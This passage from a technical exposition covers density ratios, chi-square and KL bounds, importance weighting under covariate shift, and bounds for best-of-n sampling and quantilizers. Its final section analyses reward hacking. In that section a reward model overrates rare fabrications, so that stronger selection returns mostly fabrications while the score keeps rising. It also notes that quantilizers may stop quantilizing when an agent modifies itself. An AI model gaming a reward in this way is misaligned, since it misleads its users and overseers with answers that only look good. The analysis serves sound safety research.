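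The chi-square bound is too high partly because a minority of deployment queries dominates the mean of w². The median ratio of a deployment query is exp(‖m‖²/2), or about 90, and only 7% of deployment queries have a ratio above 8,100. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, this requires about exp(KL) samples, which here equals the median ratio of about 90.

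High-dimensional shifts cause problems for other distributions too. Comparisons between treated and untreated patients usually require a density ratio with fixed upper and lower limits. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that such limits restrict how far the two groups' means can differ. If the ratio stays between 1/9 and 9, and the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the gap in means, averaged over the coordinates, is at most 0.27 with 100 coordinates and 0.027 with 10,000. The restriction is looser when the coordinates are strongly correlated, because they then carry less separate information.

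### Changing the spread

Now keep the mean at 0 and change the variance of each coordinate from 1 to s². For one coordinate,

w(x) = (1/s) · exp( (x²/2)(1 − 1/s²) ).

If the deployment distribution is narrower than the training distribution (s² < 1), the training distribution covers it. The exponent is never positive, so the ratio peaks at 1/s in the centre. If the deployment distribution is wider (s² > 1), the ratio grows without limit in both tails, where there are still queries but almost no training data. With s² = 1.5, the ratio is 3.7 at x = 3 and about 330 at x = 6.

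The second moment is less lopsided. Integrating w² against π gives, per coordinate,

1 + χ² = 1 / ( s·√(2 − s²) ), for s² < 2.

At s² = 2, w² grows exactly as fast as the training density falls, so the integral is infinite, as it is for any larger variance. For s² = 1.5, the formula gives 1.155. When coordinates are independent, their integrals multiply, so 100 coordinates with this variance give about 1.8 million.

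Halving the variance to 0.5 also gives 1.155 per coordinate, but W is now finite. It is √2 per coordinate, or about 10¹⁵ over 100 coordinates. W can therefore be finite but still far too large to use, even when χ² gives a much smaller coefficient.

When coordinates are correlated, the condition s² < 2 must hold in every direction. A lemma in *Floodgate* (2020), a paper on measuring which variables matter to a prediction, gives the formula for general means and covariances. The formula requires twice the training covariance matrix minus the deployment covariance matrix to be positive definite. If the variance doubles along even one direction, χ² is infinite.

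### Which moments survive

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, wanted to use trials recorded under one control policy to evaluate another. They worked out how heavy the tail of w is when both distributions are one-dimensional Gaussians. If deployment is wider, the moment E_π[w^α] is infinite for every order

α ≥ s²/(s² − 1), with the training variance set to 1.

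With a variance of 1.1, the 11th and all higher moments of w are infinite. With a variance of 1.5, the infinite moments start at the third, and with a variance of 2, they start at the second. Even a slight widening makes some moments infinite. When only the mean shifts, every moment is finite, but the tail of w is still heavier than exponential.

These results led Metelli and colleagues to require a finite second moment instead of a finite W, since a finite W would forbid any update that widened the policy's distribution. (Their main text states the condition as a standard deviation less than twice the original, but the formula in their appendix requires a variance less than twice the original.)

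The missing moments also limit the Hölder bounds to orders α below s²/(s² − 1), so the exponent of ε in those bounds, (α − 1)/α, is less than 1/s². For s² = 1.5, reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 reduces the bound by a factor of less than 100.

Other guarantees can still hold when χ² is infinite. At s² = 2 in one dimension, the deployment loss is highest when all the errors are in the two tails. With ε = 0.0001 and losses of at most 1, the exact worst-case deployment loss is only about 0.006.

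### When a small training error still carries over

Some unbounded ratios are harmless if the predictor improves with more data. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) gives three sets of conditions under which the deployment error of a predictor trained on N examples is at most a slowly growing multiple of ε, plus a term of roughly 1/N.

| Growth of the density ratio | Tails of the training queries | Multiple of ε, up to a constant |
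|---|---|---|
| w itself has a tail no heavier than exponential | no separate condition | log N |
| at most like the k-th power of the query's size | exponential or lighter | (log N)^k |
| at most exponential in the query's size | Gaussian or lighter | exp(c√(log N)) |

The second and third rows also require w to have a finite second moment. All three rows require a target without very heavy tails and a cap on the predictor's answers. The cap may rise with N, but the extra term rises with the cap. The idea is similar to the threshold bound in the previous section, with the threshold set high enough that the queries above it contribute only about 1/N.

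A Gaussian with a shifted mean meets the condition in the third row, where the multiple grows more slowly than any power of N. A widened Gaussian meets none of the conditions, because its density ratio grows like the exponential of x². Any proof that extended the table to widened Gaussians would have to use facts about where the errors fall, because the worst-case deployment loss shrinks only about as fast as ε to the power 1/s².

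Xu and colleagues tested the idea with five-dimensional queries from gamma distributions, which are skewed and have exponential tails. The density ratio was a multiple of the product of the coordinates, so it was unbounded. In their least noisy setting, a neural network trained only on the original distribution had a squared error 3.1 times as large in deployment as on that distribution when trained on 500 examples, and 3.7 times as large when trained on 3,000. Both errors fell steadily as the training set grew. The shift was mild by the chi-square measure, since 1 + χ² is exactly 6.

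The constants in these results don't depend on N, but they can depend on the shift and the number of coordinates. Suppose there are a million training examples and the threshold is set so that one deployment query in a million exceeds it. The threshold is then about 4.4 for a single coordinate moved by 0.3, and about 140 million for 100 such coordinates. The guarantee for the larger shift holds in the limit, but it would be useless at that sample size.

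### Texts as products of tokens

A language model writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a predictor assesses such texts, each text is a query. When a new version of the model replaces the one that wrote the training texts, the density ratio of a text is the product of its token ratios. A 200-token text whose tokens all have a ratio of 1.1 has a ratio of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

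A text with such a large ratio can be very rare. Suppose the old model chooses each token from two equally likely options and the new model chooses the first option 55% of the time. The token ratios are 1.1 and 0.9. Only the text with the first option at all 200 positions has a ratio of 190 million, and either model would almost never write it.

The chi-square divergence takes this rarity into account. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the token ratios are independent,

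1 + χ² = (1 + χ²₁)(1 + χ²₂)…(1 + χ²_H),

where H is the number of tokens and χ²ₜ is the average divergence at token t. Each factor in the example is 1.01, so 200 tokens give only 7.3. But the growth is still exponential, and 2,000 tokens give about 440 million.

Measured ratios also spread out as texts get longer. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded the logarithm of the ratio between successive versions of a model for 217,454 responses during reinforcement learning. The logarithms were roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 times the square root of the length in tokens. At 10,000 tokens, one standard deviation is a factor of about 20 in the ratio.

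A Gaussian mean shift with the same spread in log w would have a 1 + χ² of about 10,000. This is only a rough guide to the real value, because χ² depends heavily on the tails, and Mao and colleagues found tails slightly heavier than a Gaussian's. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the same accumulation in long agentic traces (records of a model working through a task in many steps), where the ratios can span several orders of magnitude.

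### When the product overstates the shift

Often, most tokens in a query add no new difference between training and deployment, although multiplying a typical token ratio by itself assumes that every token does. Suppose the assistant's users change how often they ask about each of the three classes but write the same kinds of questions within each class. The ratio for a hazard-related question is then at most 200, whether it has ten words or a thousand. The first few words may reveal the class and bring the ratio close to 200, but the later words are equally likely in training and deployment. D'Amour and colleagues point out more generally that if the ratio depends only on some summary of the query, it is enough to limit the summary's ratio.

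Shifts can also shrink from one feature to the next. If the mean of the n-th Gaussian coordinate moves by 0.3/n, then 1 + χ² never exceeds 1.16, even with infinitely many coordinates. If every mean moves by 0.3, the average of a query's coordinates approaches 0 in training and 0.3 in deployment as coordinates are added, so in the limit the two distributions have no queries in common. *Importance Sampling* (2015) attributes the collapse in high dimensions to this loss of absolute continuity, not to the product structure itself. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) adds that distributions tend to move apart as dimensions increase, but that in many practical problems of combining models with data they don't.

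*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) proves a sharper result for a Gaussian prior and its posterior given noisy measurements. With infinitely many coordinates, χ² is finite exactly when the posterior is absolutely continuous with respect to the prior, which holds exactly when a measure of effective dimension is finite. The posterior is never wider than the prior, so widening cannot make χ² infinite.

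Even if the ratio varies a lot, only the features that affect the predictor's error matter. If the excess loss is the same for all queries in a group, we can merge them into one without changing either average loss. By the data-processing inequality from the previous section, merging can lower χ² but never raise it.

Zhang and colleagues use a case of this in training language models. To adjust the model's choice of one token, they need the ratio only for the text up to that token. They prove that this ratio has lower variance than the full-text ratio whenever the two models differ on later tokens. Similarly, if a predictor's error in the two-option example depended on only 20 of the 200 tokens, 1 + χ² would fall from 7.3 to 1.22, and W from 190 million to 6.7.

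The size of 1 + χ² depends on how far the features that affect the error shift, not on how many there are. In the Gaussian example with 100 moved means, an error that depends on one coordinate gives a 1 + χ² of only 1.09. An error that depends on the sum of the coordinates gives the full 8,100, because the sum moves by three of its standard deviations. Merging texts therefore requires knowledge of both the predictor and the target. The correct answer may depend only on a text's topic, but if the predictor's output also depends on phrasing, so does its error, and texts can't be merged by topic alone.

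## Training on reweighted data

The bounds so far use W, χ² or another summary of the density ratio to limit a finished predictor's deployment loss. Someone who knows the ratio for every training query can instead use importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by its ratio. This can be done during training, to make the predictor concentrate on queries that will be more common in deployment, or afterwards, to test a fixed predictor on labelled examples from π. In both uses, the weighted losses estimate a particular predictor's deployment loss, whereas the bounds cover the worst arrangement of its errors. But the estimate comes from a finite sample, and its accuracy depends on χ².

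### The weighted average and its variance

Suppose there are n training examples with queries x₁, …, xₙ and losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ. The weighted average is

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ)·ℓᵢ.

Each term has expected value E_λ[ℓ], by the identity used to derive the bounds. The weighted average is therefore an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss, meaning it is right on average over the training samples π could have produced.

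The estimate from any one sample can still be far off. For losses between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted average is at most (1 + χ²)/n, because the variance of a single term is at most E_π[w²·ℓ²]. Even if a predictor's loss is exactly 1 on every query, the estimate has variance χ²/n, because the number of high-weight queries varies from sample to sample.

The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision as a number of examples. Suppose the losses vary only by chance, with the same mean and variance σ² at every query. An unweighted average of m losses has variance σ²/m. A weighted average of n losses, divided by the total weight, has a variance of about σ²(1 + χ²)/n. These variances are equal when m = n/(1 + χ²), which is the effective sample size. In the three-class example, 10,000 training examples have an effective sample size of about 243, largely because the ten or so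 hazard-related examples carry a fifth of the total weight.

The figure of 243 is only a guide, because the precision also depends on where the errors fall. If the assistant fails on every hazard-related query and no others, the weighted estimate of its 20% failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.063, the same as an estimate from 40 queries drawn directly from deployment. If it fails only on everyday queries, the same sample gives an estimate as precise as one from 90,000 deployment queries, since everyday queries are more common in training.

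Developers often calculate the effective sample size from the weights in the sample, as (Σw)²/Σw², but the result can be far too high. For example, if a sample of 1,000 queries happens to contain no hazard-related ones, the formula gives about 540, when the true effective size is 24. Chatterjee and Diaconis similarly warn about judging an importance-sampling estimate by the variance in its own sample.

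### Guarantees for weighted training

Training compares many predictors and picks the one with the lowest weighted average, so the estimates must be accurate for all of them at once. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give guarantees for known ratios and losses between 0 and 1. If the largest ratio W is finite and training chooses among N predictors, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them satisfies

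deployment loss ≤ weighted average + 2W·ln(N/δ)/(3n) + √( 2(1 + χ²)·ln(N/δ)/n ).

W appears only in the term that shrinks as 1/n, so χ² matters more than W in large samples. With the example's W and χ², 1,000 predictors and δ = 0.05, the two extra terms total 0.42 for 10,000 training examples and 0.10 for 100,000.

Their main theorem allows W to be infinite as long as χ² is finite and no weight is zero. It measures the richness of the class of predictors by its pseudo-dimension p, which for linear functions is roughly the number of coefficients. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

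deployment loss ≤ weighted average + 2^(5/4) · √(1 + χ²) · [ (p·ln(2en/p) + ln(4/δ)) / n ]^(3/8).

Apart from the logarithm, the extra term shrinks as n^(−3/8), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as many examples, compared with four times as many at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). The constants are also large. With the example's χ², p = 10 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 2.6 for 10,000 examples, which makes the bound vacuous. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 120 million examples.

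The exponent of 3/8 is partly a matter of presentation. As *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) explains, the proof divides each predictor's estimation error by the root mean square of its weighted loss. This gives an error of order n^(−1/2) times a slowly growing factor. To simplify the formula, Cortes and colleagues replaced that expression with its 3/4 power, which is larger and has an exponent of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. They mention that a less readable version of the theorem converges faster.

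Any valid bound must depend on χ² in some way. If W is finite, n is at least W²/χ², and the class contains a predictor with a loss of 1 everywhere, then some predictor's estimate is off by at least √(χ²/(4n)) with a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows.

In the same paper, Cortes and colleagues compared learning with and without a finite second moment. They trained linear classifiers on points from a mixture of two Gaussians and tested them on another mixture with a different spread. When the training standard deviation was 0.75 times as large as the deployment one, the weights were unbounded but χ² was finite, and the classifiers learned fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times as large, χ² was infinite, and the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples.

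### Why exp(KL) can be a much smaller number

The sample size of about exp(KL) from Chatterjee and Diaconis can be far smaller than one based on χ². By Jensen's inequality, exp(KL) is never more than 1 + χ², and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between them has no limit. For the 2,000-token texts in the previous section, where each token had a ratio of 1.1 or 0.9, 1 + χ² was about 440 million, but exp(KL) is only about 22,000.

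The two numbers answer different questions. The variance of an estimate can be enormous because of texts so rare that no realistic sample would include one, even though the estimate is usually close. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore measure the average absolute error. For a function f of the query and a sample of size n = exp(KL + t), with t ≥ 0, they prove that this error is at most

√(E_λ[f²]) · [ e^(−t/4) + 2·√( P_λ( ln w > KL + t/2 ) ) ],

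where P_λ is a probability under deployment. They also show that with many fewer than exp(KL) samples the estimate fails even for the constant function f = 1, provided that ln w is rarely far below its mean. The threshold is thus sharp only if ln w is close to its mean, KL, for nearly all deployment queries.

The three-class example violates that condition. Its KL is 1.1, so exp(KL) is about 3, but three examples are too few to estimate the assistant's deployment loss. A fifth of deployment queries have a ln w of 5.3, far above the mean. For f = 1, the second term in the bound stays at 0.89 until n reaches about 13,300, then drops to zero, leaving a bound of 0.12.

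*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* proposes an effective sample size based on KL, which is n divided by the exponential of the weights' divergence from equal weights. For the 10,000 examples it is about 3,300, which is much too optimistic for errors on hazard-related queries. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for estimating how often an event occurs with small relative error. It replaces λ in the KL divergence with the distribution of only the deployment queries where the event occurs. For the hazard class, this gives a threshold of 1,000 examples, the number needed to expect one hazard-related example.

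### Clipping the weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap c with c. This limits the influence of any one example, but it also makes the average too low. The missing part is E_π[(w − c)₊·ℓ], which for losses up to L is at most L times the hockey-stick divergence from the threshold bound.

In the three-class example, capping the weights at 20 raises the effective size of 10,000 examples from 243 to about 4,200. But it also gives each hazard-related query only a tenth of its correct weight, so if the assistant fails on all of them, the estimate is too low by 0.18. Training with these clipped weights is equivalent to training for a deployment in which 2.4% of queries are hazard-related instead of 20%.

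Cortes and colleagues found no benefit from clipping in their experiment with the 0.75 ratio. Clipping had no effect until they capped the largest 1% of weights, which made performance worse. They expect clipping to be less useful when large weights are real than when they come from errors in estimating the ratio. In the same experiment, they also tried sorting the weights into groups by size, replacing each weight with its group's average, and choosing the number of groups by cross-validation. This made learning faster than with the original weights.

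The bias from clipping can vanish if the cap rises with the sample size n. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) uses a cap of √(n(1 + χ²)). For 10,000 examples in the three-class case, this cap is about 642, which would leave every weight unchanged.

### Testing a fixed predictor

Testing a finished predictor requires labelled examples from π, but only unlabelled queries from deployment. One testing method is rejection sampling, which keeps each labelled example with probability w(x)/W, so the remaining examples follow λ. On average, it keeps n/W of the n examples, or 50 out of 10,000 in the three-class example.

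*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the examples and weights their losses. The procedure takes a list of possible settings for a system, such as the score above which it flags a transaction as fraud. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the deployment loss exceeds a chosen limit, and it approves the setting only if it rejects that hypothesis. The probability of a wrong approval is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. The guarantee assumes covariate shift, accurate weights and a known upper bound on the weights.

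On synthetic fraud data, where the aim was to catch as much fraud as possible while limiting false alarms, weighting kept false alarms within the limit and missed less fraud than rejection sampling did. In an image-classification task, weighting also allowed smaller sets of candidate labels, although the covariate-shift assumption may not have held there.

### When unweighted training is enough

If the class of models contains the target, then the target minimizes the expected loss under both π and λ. Weighting doesn't change what training is aiming for, and it adds variance. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that in many such cases ordinary training on log loss is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. For a model with d parameters and a large enough sample, its excess loss in deployment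 is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most a constant times

Tr( I_λ·I_π⁻¹ ) · ln(d/δ) / n.

I_π and I_λ are Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply the expected log loss on queries from π and λ, respectively, rises as the parameters move away from their true values. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result needs smoothness conditions and a single best fit to the data, but it does not need W to be finite.

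This trace can be small even when the density ratio is huge. In linear regression on 100 Gaussian coordinates, shifting each mean by 0.3 raises the trace from 100 to 109, so the predictor needs about 9% more data, even though 1 + χ² is about 8,100. Doubling every variance makes χ² infinite but only doubles the trace. A linear model applies the same coefficients to every query, so it can learn from common queries how to answer rare ones.

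A model that shares nothing between queries has no such advantage. If the assistant estimates a separate probability for each of the three classes, the trace is the sum of the density ratios, about 204, compared with 3 without shift. The assistant therefore needs about 68 times as much data, almost entirely because of the hazard class.

Ma and colleagues study kernel ridge regression, which is more flexible than a model with a fixed list of parameters. It fits a function by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on the function's roughness. When W is finite and the target is in the class, the unweighted version has nearly the best possible worst-case error. For a class with D dimensions, that error is about W·D/n times the noise variance. The developer doesn't need the ratio of each query but does need an upper limit on W, because the best penalty generally becomes weaker as W grows.

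Without a shift, searching only among functions no rougher than the target works as well as penalizing roughness. But Ma and colleagues construct shifts for which the constrained search has an error of at least a constant times W³/n². If W grows as n^(2/3), that error never goes to zero, while the error of the penalized version still does. The penalized version's best fit is often much rougher than the target, and the constraint rules out such fits.

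If W is infinite but χ² is finite, the guarantee for unweighted training does not apply. Weighting with the rising cap described above gives nearly the same error rate, with 1 + χ² in place of W.

### How misspecification grows with the ratio

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified, but even a small gap between the model class and the target can cause a large deployment error. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) assumes that some predictor in the class is within η of the target on every query, so its squared error is at most η² under any distribution. The paper shows that unweighted least squares can still choose a predictor whose deployment error is nearly W·η², however much data it has.

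The three-class example can illustrate their construction. Suppose the hypothesis class contains two predictors. The first is off by 0.03 on every query, so its average squared error is 0.0009 in both training and deployment. The second is exactly right on everyday and technical queries but off by 0.94 on hazard-related ones. Its training error is 0.00088, slightly lower than the first predictor's, so unweighted training selects it. Its deployment error is 0.177, nearly 200 times that of the first predictor.

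Weighted training would choose the first predictor if the sample contained enough hazard-related queries. Ge and colleagues also find that weighting is better for some misspecified models and prove that weighted likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases with a finite W.

Amortila and colleagues avoid the problem without knowing anything about λ. Their method, disagreement-based regression, compares each candidate f with every other predictor g in the class, but only on queries where their answers differ by at least a threshold τ. It subtracts g's squared loss on those queries from f's, and f's score is the largest such difference over all g. The method selects the predictor with the lowest score. In the example, with τ = 0.09, the two predictors differ by that much only on hazard-related queries. The second predictor's slight advantage on all other queries therefore no longer offsets its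 errors on these, and the method selects the first.

With τ = 3η, the deployment error of this method is at most 17η² plus a term of order W·ln N/n, where N is the number of predictors in the class. W still affects how much data the method needs, but it no longer multiplies the misspecification error. The guarantee assumes bounded answers and a finite class, though Amortila and colleagues expect that both assumptions can be relaxed. The main obstacle is computation, because the rule for selecting queries makes the objective neither smooth nor convex. They say the method doesn't appear tractable in its present form.

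### Weights in networks trained for a long time

In experiments, Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that if a neural network can classify every training example correctly, the weights have less and less effect as training continues. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why this happens with log loss and similar losses.

Once a network has separated the data, gradient descent keeps reducing the loss by making the parameters larger. The loss on an example then behaves like w·exp(−m), where w is the example's weight and m is its margin, a measure of how confidently the network gives the correct answer. Since w·exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w)), a weight of 200 acts like lowering the margin by 5.3. This shift matters early in training but becomes negligible once the margins are large. For linear classifiers on separable data, Xu and colleagues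 prove that the boundary approaches the one that maximizes the smallest margin for any bounded weights; the weights affect only how fast it does so.

Weights still change the final boundary when a linear classifier cannot separate the data, so this analysis doesn't show that weighting is useless for every large model. Noisy outcomes can also prevent separation, as when loan applicants with identical forms have different outcomes.

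### Estimated ratios

In practice developers rarely know w and have to estimate it from unlabelled queries. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, split the resulting error into two parts. Writing ŵ for the estimated ratio,

deployment loss − weighted average = E_π[(w − ŵ)·ℓ] + ( E_π[ŵ·ℓ] − weighted average ).

The second part is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows. The first part is a bias that stays the same unless the ratio estimate improves. If a developer estimates the hazard ratio as 100 when it is 200, and the assistant fails on all hazard-related queries, the estimated deployment loss is too low by 0.1 no matter how many labelled examples there are.

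Enabe and Provasi train a neural network to estimate the ratio. They require the estimate to average 1 under π, as a true density ratio does, and penalize a large second moment to keep the effective sample size from shrinking. They then derive a PAC-Bayes bound on the average loss of predictors drawn at random from a distribution that training produces. The bound grows with the KL divergence between that distribution and one fixed before training. It holds simultaneously for all sample sizes above a minimum, so developers can watch the results and decide when to stop. In tests on synthetic and real tabular data, their method had a lower deployment error than unweighted training and older ratio estimators. A version of the bound for a fixed sample size failed once. Across data splits, the failures tracked the size of the change in the labels, which the covariate-shift assumption rules out.

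Very large ratios are hard to estimate directly. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first estimates the ratio of λ to a mixture of π and λ. With an equal mixture, this relative ratio never exceeds 2. The method then caps the estimate slightly below that limit and converts it back into an ordinary density ratio.

The cap is necessary because converting a relative ratio to a density ratio can magnify small errors. For hazard-related queries the relative ratio is 1.990. An estimate of 1.985 converts to a density ratio of 132, and an estimate of 1.995 converts to 399. Liu, Fan and colleagues prove nearly optimal error rates for regression with these weights. They assume that w has a finite moment of some order above 2, that the relative ratio is smooth, and that the number of unlabelled queries grows as a power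 of the number of labelled examples.

Doubly robust correction reduces the damage from a poor ratio estimate by adding a second model. Lee and Ma analyse a version that starts with a pilot model f₀, a preliminary predictor of the answers. The pilot supplies provisional answers for unlabelled deployment queries, and the weighted training examples correct its errors. The bound on the final predictor's deployment error contains the term

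4 · √( E_π[(ŵ − w)²] ) · √( E_π[(f₀ − f\*)²] ),

where f\* is the target. The two errors multiply, so if either estimate is exactly right the term is zero. If the root-mean-square errors are 2 for the ratio and 0.05 for the pilot, the term is 0.4. Halving both reduces it to 0.1. The remaining terms depend on the number of examples and the richness of the model class, and for suitable parametric models Lee and Ma prove a faster rate of 1/n.

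Their general bound assumes bounded answers, bounded ratio estimates and a class that contains the target. The last assumption limits the bound's practical value, since Ge and colleagues show that for many parametric models that contain the target, unweighted training is as good as any method up to a constant factor. Weighting would be most useful for misspecified models, where it can change which predictor training selects, but this bound doesn't cover them.

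## Selecting answers with a learned reward

In the cases so far, the deployment queries did not depend on the predictor. The assistant's users asked more hazard-related questions whether or not it was bad at answering them. But a developer can also use a predictor to choose its own queries, as happens with a reward model. A reward model is a predictor that scores answers, and developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. They use it to pick high-scoring answers, or to train another model to write them. Here, a query x is a prompt together with a candidate answer. The distribution π describes the answers that a base model writes, and λ describes the answers that come out of the selection.

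An answer can have a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and selection favours both kinds of answer. Selection therefore raises the density ratio wherever the model overrates an answer, which has much the same effect as the adversary in the exact worst case, who placed errors where the density ratio was highest. But the developer chooses the selection rule, so she can often calculate the largest density ratio in advance, which nobody can do for a change in users' behaviour.

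### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose one in a thousand of a base model's answers to some prompt is a convincing fabrication. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The other answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. The reward model's average squared error ε is then only 0.001.

The developer uses best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. If any of the n answers is a fabrication, the method returns a fabrication.

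| n | Average score | Average true reward | Share of fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1% |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 3.2% |
| 256 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 63% |

The true reward peaks at around n = 31 and then falls, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) describes experiments by Gao and colleagues that found the same pattern in language models. As optimization moved the models away from their starting point, the learned reward rose, but a "golden" reward that stood in for human preference eventually fell.

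### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits the density ratio directly. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Actions in the top fraction keep their relative frequencies, so w is 1/q for them and zero for all others. The largest ratio W is 1/q, the mean of w² is q · (1/q²) = 1/q, and the KL divergence is ln(1/q).

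Now give every action a cost that is never negative, such as some harm that the utility estimate leaves out. By the largest-ratio bound,

E_λ[cost] ≤ (1/q) · E_π[cost].

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gave two examples when it announced her paper. Picking from the top 10% of actions has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% has at most 100 times that cost (*New paper*, 2015). These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the cost is or which actions incur it.

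Quantilizing also has the highest expected utility of any rule with this guarantee. The guarantee must hold even if all the cost falls on a single action, so the rule can choose any action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. The best rule therefore gives each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-utility action, until the total reaches 1. This is the adversary's greedy plan with utility in place of the density ratio.

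In the fabrication example, a quantilizer with q = 10% returns fabrications 1% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.85. The average true reward peaks at 0.86, when q is about 4.5%, and falls to 0.81 at q = 1%. At q = 0.1%, every answer is a fabrication. The average score keeps rising as q falls, from 0.86 at q = 10% to 1 at q = 0.1%, so the developer can't find the best q by watching the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns more generally that lowering q seems to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

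A good reward model doesn't help if ordinary actions already do a lot of harm. Suppose that ordinary actions do 100 units of harm and 101 units of good on average. A quantilizer with q = 10% may do 1,000 units of harm, and nothing guarantees that the good will grow in proportion. MIRI reports that Taylor found this weakness and another one, which appears when an agent makes many decisions. If the agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 10%, the ratio for a particular sequence of ten actions can reach 10¹⁰. This large ratio doesn't matter if the total harm is the sum of ten separate harms, because each of those grows at most tenfold. But some harms require a particular combination of actions, and for those the ratio of the whole sequence matters. The agent could instead quantilize over complete plans, which would keep the ratio at 10, but it would then have to rank all the plans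 in advance.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. The agent picks at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If 100 states pass the threshold and 5 of them have corrupt rewards, the agent picks a corrupt one 5% of the time. The chance rises to 50% if only 10 states pass, including the same 5. The paper's regret bound therefore depends heavily on how common high rewards are. The bound is weak in environments where the agent must spend most of its time travelling between rewarding states, although it still rules out the worst possible outcome.

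### The density ratio in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling also caps the density ratio. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the selected answer. Let F(x) be the probability that one draw from the base model scores no higher than answer x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two different answers have the same score, then

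λ(x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ.

The base probability π(x) is F(x) − F⁻(x). The difference aⁿ − bⁿ is at most n(a − b) whenever 0 ≤ b ≤ a ≤ 1, so w(x) never exceeds n.

If every individual answer is also very improbable, w depends only on the answer's rank u, the share of base answers that score below it. The ratio is then n·uⁿ⁻¹. Integrating over ranks gives

1 + χ² = n²/(2n − 1) and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

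For n = 64, W is 64, 1 + χ² is 32.3 and KL is 3.2 nats. The table compares these values with those of two quantilizers, one with the same W and one with the same average rank.

| Selection rule | W | 1 + χ² | KL (nats) | Average rank of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | 64 | 32.3 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/64 | 64 | 64 | 4.2 | 99.2% |
| Quantilizer, q = 2/65 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 3.5 | 98.5% |

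A quantilizer can therefore match the average rank of best-of-64 with about half the largest density ratio. This matters when losses are concentrated in the very highest-scoring answers, which best-of-64 makes nearly 64 times as common.

Ties and repeated answers change these figures. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which many researchers had used as an equality, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n almost always returns the better one when n is large, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also show that the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. For n = 64, the gap is less than 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above about one in a million, which is plausible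 for long texts but not for yes-or-no questions.

Mroueh extends the upper bound to χ² and other divergences, without assuming a finite number of answers. The proof starts from random numbers with no ties, for which the formulas are exact, and converts them into rewards and then into answers. By the data-processing inequality, neither conversion can increase a divergence.

Selection methods with equal KL can differ in how well they protect against rare errors, a difference that researchers' plots of reward against KL often leave out. A set of answers with a base probability of 0.0001 can make up at most 0.64% of the output of best-of-64. A limit of 3 nats on KL alone would allow the same set to reach 40%, as the earlier calculation showed.

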